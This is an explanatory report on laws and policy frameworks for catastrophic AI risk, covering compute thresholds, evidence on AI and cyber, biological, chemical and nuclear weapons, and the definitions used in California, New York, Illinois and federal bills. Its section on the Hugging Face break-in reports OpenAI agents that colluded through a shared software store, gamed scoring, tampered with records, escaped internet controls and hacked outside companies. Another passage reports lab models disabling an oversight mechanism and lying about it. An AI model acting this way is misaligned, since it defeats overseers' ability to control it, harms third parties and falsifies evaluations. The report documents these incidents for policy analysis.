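# Laws and policy frameworks for catastrophic AI risks, from nuclear and biological weapons to cyberattacks

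## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and what must a law on it decide?

On 16 April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The oversight would cover only the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged that AI could also worsen bias, erode privacy and disrupt jobs, but left these problems to other proposals, which theirs would supplement. They singled out these weapons because terrorists or hostile states could use them to cause widespread harm, and because a Senate subcommittee had heard testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond.

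The senators spoke of "extreme risks", and in Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* they called their framework the first from Congress to deal only with these risks. The usual term now is "catastrophic risk", which in these laws means a foreseeable risk of mass death or injury, or of very large property damage, from an AI model. Each law sets its own thresholds. California's 2025 statute sets them at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

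### Frontier models, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a computer program that has learned from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. General-purpose models can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about virology, and the most capable of them are called frontier models. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gave ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and their makers have since released far stronger models.

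AI models are awkward to regulate because they are so general. A law on nuclear material can name plutonium, but a law on AI has no comparable substance to name, because the same model can provide knowledge of viruses that helps both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* bases the contrast partly on ownership, since nuclear weapons started inside government while private companies build AI. Without a substance to name, legislators need another way to pick out the models that matter, and most have chosen training compute.

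Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while the model learns. The usual threshold is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, and the four senators adopted it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years of continuous running to reach it, so ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^23 operations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Multiplying by a thousand gives hundreds of millions for 10^26. This calculation is rough because chips get cheaper, but the result is close to the estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds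 of millions of dollars.

Compute is a stand-in for capability. Models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. When the senators wrote their letter, no known model was above the line. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, the first model estimated to pass it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027, with low and high cases of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. (The European Union set its own line ten times lower, at 10^25.) A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. It can also miss capable ones because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers increasingly improve a model after its initial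 training or give it more computing power while it answers.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send questions over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. The developer can then watch for abuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. Other developers post the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

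Downloadable weights have advantages. Researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to an outside company, and people who could never afford to train such a model can adapt it to a neglected language. But the developer cannot take the weights back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but others will have saved the file or posted it elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot force them to install a fix. Theft of the weights would have the same effect as releasing them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A government can order a company to shut down a service, but that order does not remove a file from thousands of private computers, so much of the argument over these laws concerns the period before release.

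### Uplift, misuse and loss of control

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are abbreviated as CBRN. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Cyberattacks are usually listed separately.

Whether a model is dangerous in these fields depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with the model than without it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that might walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The senators conceded that a determined person, particularly one with training, could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathers it all for a non-expert who types simple questions. A model provides next to no uplift by repeating an encyclopaedia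 entry on anthrax, but it may provide quite a lot if it can tell a beginner why an experiment failed.

The comparison can also mislead if each developer uses the models already available as its baseline. Every new model may pass because it adds little danger, but Bengio and colleagues point out that these small increases can add up to a large one.

The risks described so far involve misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm intentionally. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, can cause harm that nobody intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies this danger, raised it with the senators in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI welcomed the proposal but asked the senators to widen it, because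 a system that its makers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when the people using it mean well.

Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control, which they defined as leaving nobody with a clear path to regaining it. They also reported laboratory cases in which researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, two members of the House of Representatives cited the break-in as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without a human noticing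 or intervening. The break-in makes it harder to write a law that assumes a human attacker is behind every attack, although it was not the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues described.

The two dangers call for different rules. To guard against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, vet customers and secure the weights. Those measures do little about a system that evades its restrictions inside the company that built it. Containing that system depends on which computers it can reach, who is monitoring it and how fast they can turn it off. This could happen months before any release, so a law that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss it. California's legislature therefore included duties on developers' internal use of their models in the 2025 statute.

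### The six decisions

Any law on catastrophic AI risk has to settle six things: which harms count, who is covered, what they must do, who checks, who can stop a model and what a breach costs. A deliberately simple invented statute shows how the answers work together. Suppose a state enacts these six clauses:

1. A catastrophe is an attack with a CBRN weapon, or a cyberattack, that kills at least 100 people.
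2. The law applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.
3. The company must publish a safety plan, follow it, and test each model before release for uplift towards such an attack.
4. A state laboratory may repeat the tests at any time.
5. If harm is imminent, the state's safety commissioner may suspend the model for 30 days.
6. A company that breaks these rules pays up to $10 million.

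A company called Larkspur trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its tests show that the model gives novices real help with one stage of making a toxin, so Larkspur adds a filter, as its plan requires, and sells access to the model. The state laboratory then finds that a reworded question gets past the filter, and a customer has already found the same wording. The commissioner suspends the model, and Larkspur fixes the filter. Larkspur has broken no rule and pays nothing. If it had skipped the tests, it would owe up to $10 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training.

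Small changes to the story show gaps in the law. If a rival reaches the same capability with 9 × 10^25 operations, the law does not apply to it. If Larkspur's model, acting on its own, shuts down a stock exchange and ruins thousands of people but nobody dies, that is not a catastrophe under the first clause. If Larkspur posts the weights online on the first day, the commissioner can still sign the order binding Larkspur, but the people who downloaded the weights will keep using them.

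Legislators have filled in the six blanks very differently. Romney and his colleagues wanted a federal body to evaluate and license each frontier model before release. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had also proposed licences, in August 2023. California relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute), keep to it and report safety incidents to the state, with civil penalties for violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, government-licensed private organisations would assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that failed to comply would face civil or criminal penalties.

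IBM rejected most of these measures. Its vice president for government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters in 2024 that the government should not license models but should hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. That answers the fourth and sixth questions, since a court does the checking after the event and sets the damages. It offers little on the fifth, because awarding damages after an attack does not stop the model.

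### From a framework to a law

Only a few of these texts are binding, though news reports often describe them all as AI rules. The weakest form is the voluntary commitment, a company's own promise. By 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write if-then plans, which commit a company to certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. A company can rewrite such a promise whenever it likes, unless a law makes it binding. California's legislators gave a different reason for acting, which was that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the statute as an attempt to turn years of these promises into duties that the state can enforce.

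A policy framework is a lawmaker's or government's outline of what a law should do. The senators attached a two-page framework to their 2024 letter, with four options for the agency in charge, and their press release invited public comments by 17 May. The framework had no legal force and contained no wording that a court could apply. The term can be confusing because companies' safety plans and advisory booklets, such as the one from the Federation of American Scientists, are also called "frameworks".

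A discussion draft may come next, written in statutory language and circulated for criticism before any member formally files it. Members also announce bills that they have not yet filed. In mid-September 2026 WLRN, a public radio station in Florida, found two bills on advanced AI that House members had introduced, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and several more that existed only as announcements or drafts. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee, but it is still only a proposal. In Congress the House and the Senate must both pass the same text, and the president must then sign it or Congress must override his veto. States work in much the same way, with the governor in the president's place. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor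 Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and developers had to obey it from 1 January 2026.

Federal bills also face a deadline. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. A member can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it starts from the beginning, often before different committee members. Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that his proposal was unlikely to become law that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". He and his colleagues, now joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, which Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced in December, when that Congress had only weeks left. Brad Carson, the president of an advocacy group that supported the bill, was already calling it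 a "launchpad for action next Congress" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse then unless they become law first.

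## What evidence links AI to nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber attacks?

Laws on catastrophic AI risk tend to list nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber attacks together, but the evidence linking AI to each is very different. Researchers can have a model attack a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds, and in 2026 they also had real break-ins to study. They cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they measure performance on harmless substitute tasks. Governments keep most of their testing of AI for nuclear risks secret, and little evidence about AI and chemical weapons is public.

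### Cyberattacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

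These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

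The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders, it lacked security tools that companies often have, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

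Those figures went out of date soon afterwards, when AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results, along with one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so an examiner who tested only the first would have underestimated the model.

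AISI also estimates how fast models' cyber abilities are growing. It tracks the length of the longest cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI calculated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. There is little data on long tasks, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. For most of the tasks, AISI also used experts' estimates of the time instead of measuring it.

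On 1 December 2026 the institute answered part of the objection about easy targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

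Zero Energy differed from a real company in several ways. It ran automated protection software, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off an important Windows defence for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result applies to the underlying models, not the products customers use.

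Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

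These models still fail many harder tests. Irregular, an outside testing company, sets them problems on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. OpenAI sets its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", at a comparable level of difficulty. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and in September 2026 it named Astra its first Critical model.

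The results with safeguards disabled matter most for downloadable models, because users can remove their refusals. Haigh estimated that these models were four to six months behind the frontier and expected some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

Outside the laboratory, AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that connect AI models to conventional hacking tools. Some caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold. But according to NCSC guidance covered in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers used old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that an ordinary attacker lacked.

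In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down because of a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone, and his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Pension and welfare payments continued, so the known effects fell far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the laws describe.

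### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to capture a flag.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. On 8 July OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw specified in the exercise could not be exploited. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed that they could see one another's activity in Artifactory, the shared store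 from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises, which would probably have been enough to pass. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, and they spent the next days trying to fool it by tampering with the exercises, the scoring or their own records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed such a check. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

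OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. An earlier sign came in May, when agents first sent each other unexpected messages through Artifactory, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reports that the agents got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service.

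METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and read from a set of about 1,300 agent records. It took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its account is limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication and some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

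AISI had a similar failure the same month. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

These incidents provide little evidence about how much AI would help terrorists, because no human attacker was involved. They show that current agents can break into a working company's systems, and that the people running a test may not notice this or may misjudge what they see.

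### Biological weapons

On written tests, the best models now outperform experts at planning laboratory work, diagnosing failed experiments and recalling biological knowledge. These results do not show that a beginner with a model can do the work. Much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by repeating a procedure and that is hard to convey in written instructions. A novice might carry out a model's perfect advice clumsily, or might not know what to ask.

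In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It was the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. Hong's team randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The team registered its plan in advance, and independent judges scored the work.

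The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The groups were about the same size, so that is four people compared with five. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing novices' chances of success, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

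Almost nobody in the trial finished, which is evidence against the view that a chatbot can turn amateurs into virologists. But with so few people finishing, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. If AI truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a rough calculation shows that a trial of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The result rules out a dramatic effect on beginners from mid-2025 models, but not a moderate one.

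The trial by Hong and colleagues also doesn't show what later models can do. Models from late 2026 are far more capable, and agents can now work through long problems without waiting for the user's next question. But lab work still requires the same tacit skills, so the benefit to novices may have grown much less than the models' test scores. Only another trial can settle this, and trials take so long that the models tested are old by the time the results come out. Hong and colleagues also did not study trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might get more from an expert-level adviser.

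Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that models improve planning more than execution.

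In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, a label for models that might help novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI applies this label as a precaution, often because its tests could not rule out the danger, and has not shown that a novice succeeded in creating such a threat. The same month, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its next threshold, which concerns help to much better-resourced programmes, but acknowledged in the model's system card that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had reached that threshold.

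### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Most specialists consider material, not knowledge, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants, years of work and a great deal of money, and international inspectors and intelligence agencies look for signs of production. Existing stocks are under guard.

Keeping bomb designs secret gives little protection, as an experiment begun in 1964 showed. The Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets to design a nuclear bomb, and they produced a credible design from public sources in about three years. An AI model that did the same in an afternoon would save time, but a group using it would still have no uranium. AI could plausibly be more useful to a government that already has a nuclear industry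 and needs help with engineering, which is a different danger from the lone novice the senators described in 2024.

US agencies have tested this with at least one developer, Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began examining the company's models in a classified setting in 2024. The detailed findings are secret, but *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) announced a classifier that Anthropic worked on with the agency and the national laboratories. The classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, was right 96% of the time in early tests. That figure measures how well the program sorts conversations, not how much help the model would give someone trying to build a weapon.

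Radiological weapons need no fissile material and could instead use radioactive sources from hospitals or industry. The limit is again mostly physical access, and such a device would be more likely to contaminate an area and cause panic than to kill thousands. No public trial has tested whether AI makes one easier to build.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear states' own use of AI poses a separate danger from terrorism. Their armed forces could use it to interpret satellite and radar data for early warning, or to advise leaders during a crisis. A convincing false alarm leaves only a few minutes for a decision. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was an error. An officer who has learned to trust an AI system might not overrule it.

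In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five general-purpose models in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no state is known to have let one make a launch decision, so the study is more a reason for caution than a forecast.

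Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress put a similar policy statement in that year's defence act. Most bills on catastrophic AI risk do not address this issue. They regulate companies that develop models, so a company could comply with them all while an army connected the company's software to a nuclear warning system.

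### Chemical weapons

The best-known result on chemical weapons comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT. The researchers took a program they used to find medicines and reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent and many compounds new to the researchers, who made none of them. A predicted molecule is still far from a weapon, because someone has to synthesise it, keep it stable and spread it, and many of the predictions would turn out wrong.

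The program was also small and specialised, so a law built around 10^26 operations would not have covered it.

It is much harder to find out how much a chatbot would help a would-be chemical attacker. System cards often cover chemical and biological weapons together, with most of the detail on biology. The closest thing to a benchmark for human effort without AI is the 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground, in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production building, but its sarin was still impure. A good adviser might have corrected some of its mistakes, though nobody has published a test of whether a chatbot could do so. The cult would still have had difficulties with equipment and secrecy.

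### How far the doubts go

Sceptics of these laws mainly argue that the information is already available, that the physical work is the hard part, and that much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models.

The argument about information is persuasive in biology, where Hong's control group had only the internet and finished the tasks about as often as those with a model. Those who favour regulation can reply that Hong's pooled estimate does not rule out that a model helps more than a search engine. The argument hardly applies to cyberattacks, because in AISI's tests the model carried out the attack itself rather than passing information to a person.

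Physical bottlenecks are decisive for nuclear weapons, at least for small groups, and they slow down anyone working with chemicals or viruses. A hacker needs only a computer and a connection, which is probably the main reason the evidence on cyberattacks has developed so much faster than the rest. Defensive uses count too, because companies can use the same AI models to find and fix their own weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations but does not expect it to change attackers' goals much.

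Developers that report on their own models choose the tests and thresholds and decide what to publish. They might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers or play it down to avoid a delay. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, for example, that the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but outsiders have limited means of checking that claim. The criticism of self-reporting applies less to AISI, which is part of a government, and to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent. But AISI and METR both depended on developers for access to the models or the records.

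The case is therefore strongest for cyberattacks. Government tests, an outside investigation and real intrusions support the claim that models can attack networks with little or no human help, though no public evidence ties a model to a catastrophe as large as those the laws define. The evidence for biology is moderate and disputed. Models clearly have the knowledge, but the one large trial found no clear benefit for novices, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. The public evidence on chemical weapons is weak and concerns specialised programs more than chatbots. The public evidence is weakest for nuclear weapons, where the physical obstacles are greatest and the relevant test results are secret.

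## Which harms and which developers do the laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk, and all three define the term in almost the same words. The definition in AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 recurs in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

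- the model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the harm figure and one of these descriptions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them all in a single list of four items. It also gives the figure as "50 or more" people, while the statute requires at least 51. If a model that controls railway signals malfunctioned and 60 passengers died, the harm would be large enough, but the incident would probably fit none of the three descriptions.

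Three federal bills differ in which harms and developers they cover. Senator Romney and his colleagues proposed the first, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows most of California's definition.

| Law or bill | Harm threshold | Listed pathways | Does loss of control count? | Training compute | Revenue tiers |
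|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (S. 5616) | None | CBRN and cyber threats | No | Over 10^26 | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | None | Weaponisation by an adversary; threats to critical infrastructure; erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets; scheming | Yes, very broadly | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Yes | Over 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months |
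| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Same as the FRONTIER Act | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Yes | Over 10^26 | Large: over $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| EU AI Act | No figure | Open-ended, including CBRN and cyber risks | Yes | Presumption above 10^25; the Commission can designate others | None |

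The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which is broader than the harms covered by the American state laws. It includes large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, gives weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples, but a regulator could add others. The American state laws have a closed list, which makes it easier for developers to predict what counts but may leave out a danger that nobody thought of in 2025.

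### The phrases that decide cases

The state laws do not define "foreseeable", so courts will have to define it. In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. For example, if a company's tests show that its model can guide a beginner through the hardest stage of making a toxin, an attack is foreseeable even if the chance of one in any given year is small. The word "material" excludes trivial risks. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an earlier version of New York's law was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

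The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. A model would probably meet this test if a group relied on it to fix a failed synthesis, but not if the group used it to translate a manifesto. The same test applies to software that includes a frontier model, so damage from a hacking tool does not count if the model contributed little to it.

The phrase "single incident" may matter just as much. If an AI system ran a fraud on its own and took $2,000 from each of a million people, it would have stolen $2 billion, but whether that is one incident or a million is open to argument. The FRONTIER Act and New York's law don't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Otherwise, an embarrassing product launch could meet the billion-dollar threshold just by lowering a company's share price.

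California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all exclude information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore argue that the information was already available in a textbook, but not that it was available from a rival's chatbot. This partly addresses the concern that each new model will seem safe when compared with the previous one. The Romney bill addressed the same problem by measuring risk against what a person could do without any covered frontier model, although that baseline still allowed for help from smaller AI models.

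Advice that a model assembles from scattered sources is harder to classify. If it combines forty papers into one working procedure, the procedure isn't public even though every fact in it is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether the assistance was publicly available, while the state laws' test is whether it was expert-level. Simple but unpublished advice could count under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The exclusion does little to protect the developer of an agent that breaks into a network, because the harm comes from the agent's actions.

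The state definitions have a gap for cyberattacks, where the evidence of danger is strongest. Suppose criminals use a model to attack a group of hospitals, directing it at each step, and 60 patients die. The attack seems to fall outside the definitions because humans oversaw the model and it did not help with a CBRN weapon. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack because it adds cyber weapons to the list, though it does not define the term. Coverage under the state definitions also depends on how much oversight counts as "meaningful". In the AI Security Institute's tests, people set the goal and the model worked for hours. A criminal who did the same would be providing little oversight, so the definitions might cover that attack.

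### How the laws count fine-tuning

All four texts add up the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant change by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, and in reinforcement learning a model improves by trial and error.) A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by dividing the work into stages. For example, a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26, so it has a frontier model.

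It is less clear whether the laws cover a small firm that downloads another developer's frontier model and adapts it for a few thousand dollars. The adapted model is still above the computing-power threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the small firm is not one. The Romney bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill extends to anyone who "substantially modifies" or owns one for use in commerce.

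### When is a model out of control?

MIRI asked for the Romney bill's required tests to cover loss of control, but the bill limited them to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber risks. It also provided for a study of unforeseen dangers every two years.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines loss of control very broadly. It lists seven kinds, including behaving contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the last of the seven mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asks for 500. This breadth is less of a problem because the bill uses the definition to decide what government testers should look for, but the definition would be unworkable as a trigger for fines.

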